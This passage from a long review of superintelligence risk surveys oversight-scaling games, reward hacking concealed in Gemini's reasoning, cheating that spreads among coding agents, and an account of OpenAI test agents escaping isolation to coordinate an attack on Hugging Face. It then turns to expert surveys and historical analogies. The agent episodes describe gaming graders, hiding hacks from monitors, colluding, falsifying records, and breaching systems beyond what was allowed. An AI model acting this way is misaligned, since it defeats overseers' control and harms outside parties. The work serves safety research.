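- **Three steps.** Each Guard is now about 33 points ahead of its opponent and wins 55 percent of the time, but the chance that all three win is only 16 percent.

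Two steps are therefore best, though only slightly better than one. Each extra step makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance of failure. When a game strongly favours the Guard, nesting can help far more, and in some of the calculated cases it raises the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, intermediate steps appear not to help.

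Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four games, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game. The estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, so oversight is unreliable in all four games at this gap.

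These figures are extrapolations from 14 models whose general ability ranged from 1103 to 1377 points, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, well short of 400. Engels and colleagues extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that the lines never level off. They find that success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows. Nobody knows how many points ahead a superintelligence would be, or whether the scale would still mean anything.

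The games are artificial too. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and a model acting out an escape may be much better or worse at it than one really trying to escape. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames. The debate results depend on the two debaters really opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Newer debate experiments have had mixed results and haven't settled whether the method works.

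The approach is more useful than the particular numbers because it lets researchers compare oversight methods and look for ones that favour the Guard from the start, and increasingly so as models improve. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually give an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes control, which their present games can't provide.

### An accidental penalty at Google

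Many current AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers use other models to search that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. One such misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.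 Anyone who counted only the hacking-related terms would have wrongly thought that the penalty was working.

If hacks increased in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its hacks would then have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start.

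The run was small and no production model came out of it, but Google could compare it with a similar run done after it had hidden the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

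Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon, the company's new model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Developers usually test one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Its 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model.

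Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions were not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not finish. An agent could therefore act honestly by submitting code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

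When the agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and gave no example of cheating, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. The sentence was true and looked harmless, so a developer could easily have included it without expecting any effect.

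Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an "accepted" label may work as permission and because the record shows agents a method that passes the test. The second explanation fits the copying of rejected cheats, because they also show a method that passes.

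Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no labels. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Cheating didn't always carry over. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

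Warnings from honest agents helped as well. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. The timing mattered a great deal. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. When the same cheat had no label, 20 percent cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the one exception to the whole pattern, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This does not establish that Anthropic has solved the problem, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were also programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

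Still, the results show that testing a model as a single agent can be badly misleading about how it behaves in a group. This is a problem for any plan in which AI systems do research together or supervise one another. Vaid suggests some simple precautions, such as accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

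A much more serious case of agents cheating together occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than the ones it offers customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

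The two main accounts, both from 26 August 2026, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second with a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the agents involved had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among these 198.

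The agents were looking for a way to fool OpenAI's automated scorer. They soon had the answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. One hesitated, then joined after another agent gave it approval. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR also found that agents had falsified records on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

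OpenAI missed several warnings. Agents had started using a similar message board during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of it late that month. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm did not lead to an investigation until 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later.

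OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In a later test, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one.

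The company has since isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It paused some of its training while it made these changes, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted in its report. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

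*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another incident, in June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. According to The Decoder, METR published a report in May on 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Großmann notes that recent audits of developers' monitoring have also found gaps in coverage and ways to evade it.

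### Two readings of the same failures

Some people see these failures as a preview of worse ones. In The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*, Yampolskiy treats the July attack as early evidence that AI systems can evade oversight and coordinate without people knowing. Clark suggests that such incidents will become more likely as systems become more capable. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get.

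The argument is that a more capable system would be better at finding weaknesses, organising other agents and falsifying its records, all of which made the attack possible. It would also be harder to investigate. METR already needed AI agents to read the transcripts, and people will depend more on such help as systems produce more material that humans can't follow.

The other view is that engineers make things safe by finding and repairing failures, as they did in aviation. The investigators identified several causes of the July attack, including impossible tasks, missing monitoring and agents that trusted each other too easily, and OpenAI is working on all of them. The models were also doing hacking tests without their usual safeguards, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do in ordinary use. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's test and the hundredfold reduction in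 OpenAI's suggest that misbehaviour depends heavily on how developers train and deploy a model, not only on how capable it is.

Both views could be correct for a while, if developers fix every failure of weaker systems and then face a failure that nobody can recover from.

The most obvious evidence that would help decide between the pessimists and the optimists is how often agents seriously misbehave per task, under the same safeguards, as they become more capable. A rising rate would support the pessimists and a falling one the optimists. The 44 incidents in METR's report can't show which is happening without the number of tasks the agents performed and some idea of how thoroughly anyone looked for misbehaviour.

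Repairs should also work against failures that nobody had in mind when designing them. OpenAI's first repair in July removed one message board, but the agents built another, so it did not prevent even the same failure. Training models to stop when a task is impossible is more promising because it addresses a cause. If models trained this way also behave well in quite different situations, that would be good evidence for the optimistic view, but the pessimistic view becomes more likely if misbehaviour appears somewhere else after each repair.

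It also matters who discovers a failure and when. In July, Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If developers stopped a long series of incidents before anyone else was affected, that would suggest that oversight is keeping up.

Researchers can test extrapolation by fitting curves like those of Engels and colleagues to older models, predicting how well a new Guard would do against a new Houdini, and then running the games. Accurate predictions over several generations of models would make it more reasonable to assume that the curves extend to superintelligence, but would not prove it. A sudden break in the trend would be a reason to distrust all such estimates.

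An apparent improvement would be the hardest evidence to interpret, because a model that has stopped misbehaving can look just like one that has become better at hiding it. Vaid cites experiments from 2026 in which models learned to conceal reward hacking even though the penalty applied only to their final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. So Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative.

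Google discovered the effect of its accidental penalty because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. A decline in misbehaviour is therefore more convincing if it also appears in evidence that training has not encouraged the model to distort. Such evidence is available for programming tasks, where people can read and run the code. It would be much harder to get for a superintelligence whose solutions people could not understand.

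## What experts and the public say

People draw opposite conclusions from the same experiments and incidents, so governments will have to rely partly on expert judgement. A government that adopted the rule in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would also need a way to tell whether the required "broad scientific consensus" existed.

### Who signed the Statement

The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Five were Nobel laureates, of whom only Hinton is an AI researcher. Hardin also lists political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, as well as religious leaders, actors and Prince Harry.

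More than 15,000 people had signed the Statement by the evening of 22 October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's more recent totals differ, with 134,015 signatures on its list of open letters but 71,390 on the Statement's own page. The lower total includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Ekō also has a separate petition with 340,000 signatures, *The Human Statement*, which asks for powerful AI to remain under meaningful human control.

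Neither total can be used to measure what AI researchers as a profession believe, because a petition records who agreed but not how many people read it and declined. The names do show that some of the most accomplished people in the field support a prohibition, so it is not a fringe view. But they don't justify the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "experts want to ban it", if he meant experts in general.

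*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers gave an average of 16.2 percent in 2023. Part of the gap may come from small changes to the question and two years of progress in AI, but people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

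Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a statement in which AI company employees ask the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. These employees know the technology well, but readers can't infer their colleagues' views from the number who signed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can show the range of opinion because it also includes people who aren't worried. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest, with 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 percent of those it had invited. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, so the other half averaged at least 27 percent.

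These figures are a limited measure of how dangerous researchers consider superintelligence, because they also depend on how likely researchers think anybody is to build it. Suppose one researcher is sure that somebody will build it and sees a 5 percent chance of disaster. Another sees a 10 percent chance that somebody will build it, but a 50 percent chance of disaster if they do. Both would answer 5 percent, although the second considers superintelligence ten times as dangerous.

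*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups: those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Some may have known the idea by another name, but the result suggests that many people who build AI have not studied the main arguments about losing control of it.

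In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many favoured stopping.

Forecasts of AI progress vary widely too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts mostly forecast much slower progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040.

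Readers can easily misunderstand a survey, as one result from the same panel shows. The organisers had presented it as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress by 2030. As a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out, the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert who was certain that this share would be 23 percent would put the chance of a majority saying so at zero. The organisers corrected the report.

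Reviews of the evidence also find no agreement on the probability of losing control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it "particularly contested", probably in part because the available evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate from. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds no expert consensus on it either, but cites broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to pose this risk.

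Well-known individuals disagree even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99 percent from Yampolskiy. These numbers are not strictly comparable, since some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

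In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A survey that asked only whether alignment was going well could therefore count him as either an optimist or a pessimist.

### Irving's estimate and LeCun's optimism

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate as a safety method, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME in October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause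 AI development now.

According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the essay, Irving thinks a system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He thinks companies already train for very similar skills. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed some skill at hacking and coordination, but this is far from evidence that they could have killed anyone.

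Irving said in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) that alignment was solvable and that progress was slow, so his estimate of 50 percent does not necessarily mean he considers the problem nearly hopeless. When Yudkowsky said in an August 2026 debate with him that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, Irving raised his hand to signal strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Both men want to stop the race to superintelligence, so support for a halt does not reliably show how hard someone thinks alignment is.

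Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI and the founder of AMI Labs, thinks people can manage the risk. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. In that reconstruction, he argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so developers can improve its safety as they go. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. For example, if an AI system tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will be at least as clever and will block the attempt, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

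An assistant that works like a spam filter is a good defense against a single hostile system, provided it acts in the user's interest. Assistants are a weaker defense if they share the attacker's faults or cooperate with it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with one another in July. LeCun's argument therefore relies on at least some of the defending systems being well aligned.

### Where the arguments part

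*Why They Disagree* also investigates what such disputes are about. Its researchers used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast and break the reasoning behind each into premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for incompatible premises. They called a disagreement a "root" if it did not depend on any other.

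Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40 percent of the roots and forecasts for 26 percent. Current facts made up only 19 percent, although they were 39 percent of the premises, and values made up 11 percent. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit this pattern. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. They part over three questions:

- whether capability will increase slowly enough for safety measures to keep up;
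- whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable;
- whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and they may not give all their reasoning in one interview. They also leave many values unstated, so the language models had to infer them. But an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months also found that causes and forecasts mattered more than values.

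Research can settle questions of cause and effect, and the first of LeCun and Yampolskiy's questions becomes easier to answer as AI improves. The second, whether people could recover if a superintelligence failed, is much harder because the most direct test is to let one fail. If the disagreement depends mainly on the second question, Irving is probably right that it will stay open too long.

### What the public wants

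The Statement also requires "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute published its own poll of Americans alongside it. According to Hardin's summary, 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes the first result differently in its newsletter, saying that about two in three adults oppose creating superintelligence at least until it is "proven safe and controllable". Proof is a stricter condition than scientific agreement, and "at least" could include people who never want superintelligence. Tegmark went further and told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5 percent from 100, but someone who rejects unregulated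 development may want only modest rules.

Polls by news organisations also find widespread worry. About two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) identifies the poll as Politico's. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

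The CBS result is compatible with the institute's poll, because someone can want ordinary AI to develop more slowly and also want to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Campaigners therefore can't count everyone who wants slower development as a supporter of prohibition, and companies can't cite the CBS poll as evidence that people would accept superintelligence. All three polls are American, and the Statement does not specify whose support it requires.

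### Could anyone measure a scientific consensus?

Scientists do not currently agree that superintelligence will be safe. Hinton, Bengio and Irving reject that view, and many ordinary AI researchers see a substantial risk of disaster. This disagreement is easy to see, but it would be much harder to establish that a consensus had formed.

Small differences in wording would affect which views count toward a consensus. The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A later declaration, in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, requires only consensus that it "can be done" that way. A scientist might believe that a careful developer could build it safely but expect the actual developers to neglect precautions. That view could count toward the consensus required by the declaration, but not the one required by the Statement.

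The choice of experts could matter even more. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, but many such researchers have never worked on safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced three substantive works. This rule selects people who know the subject, but people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to choose such work. Only nine worked at the companies that build the most advanced AI, whose employees may know most about how the systems behave but also have a financial interest in the answer.

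Suppose a government asks 900 general AI researchers and 100 safety specialists whether a safety method is good enough. If 90 percent of the general researchers and 40 percent of the specialists say yes, 85 percent say yes overall. The result would look like a broad consensus, even though most of the specialists think the method would fail.

Other fields may also be able to contribute. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he joined because he did not know how worried to be, not as an expert. He thinks mathematicians' training suits them to the subject. For instance, they could check a proof about a safety method, but they would have no special ability to judge whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system.

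Even near-unanimity can mislead if people have not reached their views independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models' closer agreement doesn't make their estimate more reliable, since they learned from much of the same text. Agreement among scientists could mislead in the same way if they all relied on the same few safety tests.

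A government could avoid some of these problems by choosing the experts, the question and the required level of agreement before anyone proposes a method. If it waited until a company had a system ready to build, the company and its opponents would know which choice of experts favoured them. The government could also publish the specialists' answers separately and ask all the experts what evidence they relied on.

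## Earlier unsolved problems and what a failed search shows

Experts who disagree about superintelligence often appeal to history. Optimists cite aircraft, nuclear reactors and the Moon landing, which all lacked a method until somebody found one. Pessimists cite perpetual motion, which is impossible. Since both kinds of problem exist, the examples alone prove little. More useful questions are how the solvable problems differed from the impossible ones, and how much people can infer from searching for a while without success.

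### The case from engineering

In October 1903, two days after a government-funded American flying machine fell into the Potomac River, the New York Times suggested that a working one might be a million to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew that December. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor. When President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, NASA had not yet chosen a route for its spacecraft.

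These cases refute anyone who infers that a thing is impossible because nobody knows how to do it. LeCun's version of the argument is stronger because it is about safety in particular. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, he says that airliners became extremely safe only through decades of careful engineering. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but it takes real expertise to design one that doesn't. He told the BBC, as TechSpot reports, that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed. (The year is slightly unlucky, since Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one in January 1930, but his first engine did not run until 1937.)

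LeCun says that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. Engineers make a particular design safe, so if he is right, the lack of a safety method is what one should expect at this stage.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example of this kind of learning. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. To simulate repeated flights, investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. They found that the cause was metal fatigue around openings in the cabin, and later airliners avoided it.

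TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. Aviation could recover from each crash because engineers were still alive to study it. LeCun says it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it, and he expects AI developers to avoid taking a comparable risk with everyone's life. His argument therefore depends on developers being able to learn how to make stronger AI systems safe by testing weaker ones.

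He also envisions developers building in objectives that the system can never violate, and he thinks writing these would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But people find gaps in laws. Courts and legislatures can then close those gaps, which again assumes that society survives the first violation.

### Problems that had no solution

Remmelt Ellen's *The Control Problem* contrasts successes such as flight and the Moon rocket with problems that capable people worked on for decades or longer before someone proved them impossible to solve. Ellen suggests that long-term safe AGI could belong to either group.

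In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines, which would have to do work forever without any outside source of energy. The Academy argued from mechanics that such machines were impossible, and the law of conservation of energy, which physicists formulated in the 1840s, rules them out. The Academy also stopped examining attempts to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. There it relied mainly on its long experience of failed attempts, and a mathematician proved the construction impossible in 1882.

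Another of Ellen's examples is a consistent formal system for mathematics that is both complete and decidable. A system is complete if it can prove or refute every statement it can express, and decidable if an algorithm can determine whether any statement has a proof. The mathematician David Hilbert had worked for about thirty years to put mathematics on secure foundations when he declared in 1930, "We must know. We will know!" By then Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent system of this kind can be complete, even for the arithmetic of whole numbers. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine whether each statement in such a system has a proof.

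But some impossible problems have a slightly weaker version that people can solve. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication does have a complete and decidable system, which Mojżesz Presburger described in 1929. Ellen also lists a database that nobody can build, one spread over several computers that always gives consistent answers, always responds and keeps working when the connection between the computers breaks. Banks and websites manage anyway, because their engineers decide in advance whether the database should refuse some requests or risk outdated answers while the connection is down. If permanently guaranteed safety turned out to be impossible, it would still be an open question whether a weaker kind was available and good enough.

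Ellen describes what an impossibility proof for AI would require. Somebody would have to define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe", state the rules that any such system must obey, and derive a contradiction. The essay then sketches an argument in two parts:

- **Control is incomplete.** To control its effects on the world, a system has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate the results of possible actions, compare them with its values and correct course. It misses something at every step, and the omissions compound.
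- **The uncontrolled effects favour machines.** AI that no longer needs people has to replace its own worn-out parts. Parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help produce more such parts will become more common, whatever anyone intended. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and machines tolerate a far wider range of conditions than human bodies do. The planet would gradually come to suit the machines and not people.

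Ellen leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity, so this is a hypothesis about where a proof might be found. Incomplete control may still be enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room's temperature steady while detecting almost nothing else that happens there. Ellen recognises this and asks whether the control people can achieve exceeds the control they need, but estimates neither. The second part also assumes that the system's components vary when it replaces them. A factory that checked every new component against a fixed blueprint would leave little variation for selection to act on, though Ellen would probably answer that a system that keeps learning also keeps changing its blueprints.

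*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that develops Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion, acknowledges one difference. A motion machine stops because it loses energy, whereas a learning machine would keep running but gradually stop behaving as its makers intended. A larger difference is that physics forbids perpetual motion only for machines without outside energy, but people could supply a control system with power, spare parts and corrections for as long as they liked. Computers already keep files intact for decades by storing extra copies and repairing errors faster than they accumulate.

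The essay's analogy fits better the longer safety has to last, so it is a weak argument against a plan to keep a system safe for twenty years. According to a reply to the essay, humanity is also a perpetual learner with no guarantee against destroying itself. If the lack of a permanent guarantee were decisive, it would count against humanity as well.

### Four differences between the cases

Four questions help to separate these problems and show where superintelligence fits.

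| Problem | Was a law of nature or logic in the way? | Could people observe and survive failures? | Could they test parts separately? | Did the object work against its makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe aircraft | No | Yes, at the cost of many lives | Yes | No |
| Nuclear reactors | No | Yes, though some accidents were severe | Mostly | No |
| Moon landing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual motion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
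| Complete, decidable arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe superintelligence | Nobody has shown one that covers every design | Perhaps not | Only partly | Possibly |

The solvable problems differ from the impossible ones only in whether a law rules out a solution. People could survive failed attempts at perpetual motion as well as failed attempts at flight, so survivability doesn't distinguish the two. For superintelligence, the undecidability theorems are the closest thing to such a law, but they don't rule out verifying that particular designs are safe.

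When the relevant law is unknown, the next best evidence that a problem can be solved is a working example in nature. Birds had always shown that something heavier than air could fly, and radioactive elements showed that atoms release energy. Natural examples of a weaker mind reliably keeping a much stronger one safe are harder to find. A baby comes closest, since its needs govern what its far more capable parents do. But evolution took millions of years to give parents their concern for babies, and did so imperfectly.

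The other three questions are about how much harm is done in the course of learning. NASA lost three astronauts in a fire on the launch pad in 1967 and redesigned the spacecraft. Before the landing, one crew tested the lander in Earth orbit and another flew one to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the first reactor in small steps, comparing the measurements with his predictions after each step. AI developers have also been able to learn this way so far. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews a year in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies, and everyone survived those failures. But a superintelligence might fail in a way that leaves nobody to fix it.

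AI systems are also harder to test part by part. An engineer can run a jet engine on a stand because it does nearly the same job there as on the aircraft. Developers can test an AI system's monitor or off switch in isolation, but how well these work depends on how the system responds to them.

The last difference may matter most. MIRI thinks a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to pass its tests. The optimists' usual examples, such as metal fatigue, involve nothing like this. Codes are a better comparison because their designers have always had to expect an intelligent opponent, and their record is mixed. German officers trusted the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War while the Allies read their messages. Even then, the opponent was outside the machine, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong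 goals would itself be the opponent.

### A safety calculation made before the test

One wartime question resembles the problem of superintelligence in that a mistake could have killed everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Nobody could find out by trial and error. Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in 1946.

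Their reasoning is fairly simple in outline:

1. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.
2. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse. Nobody had measured this properly, so the physicists used assumptions that favoured ignition.
3. The loss comes mainly from radiation, because fast-moving electrons in very hot gas give off light and X-rays.
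4. At every temperature they considered, the loss exceeded the gain. The reaction would therefore die out.

The report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

This is the best historical example of people establishing that something was safe before trying it, and it shows that safety doesn't always have to come from trial and error. The physicists succeeded because they could describe the disaster exactly, knew the laws involved and could use pessimistic assumptions where data was missing. The air also had no goals, so it would behave the same way whatever anyone calculated.

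Nine years later, American physicists got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the bomb in the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the reaction, so even perfect arithmetic would have given the wrong answer. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how far people can trust proofs, observes that a flawed proof usually turns out to have a true conclusion, but that gives little reassurance about mistakes in the physics.

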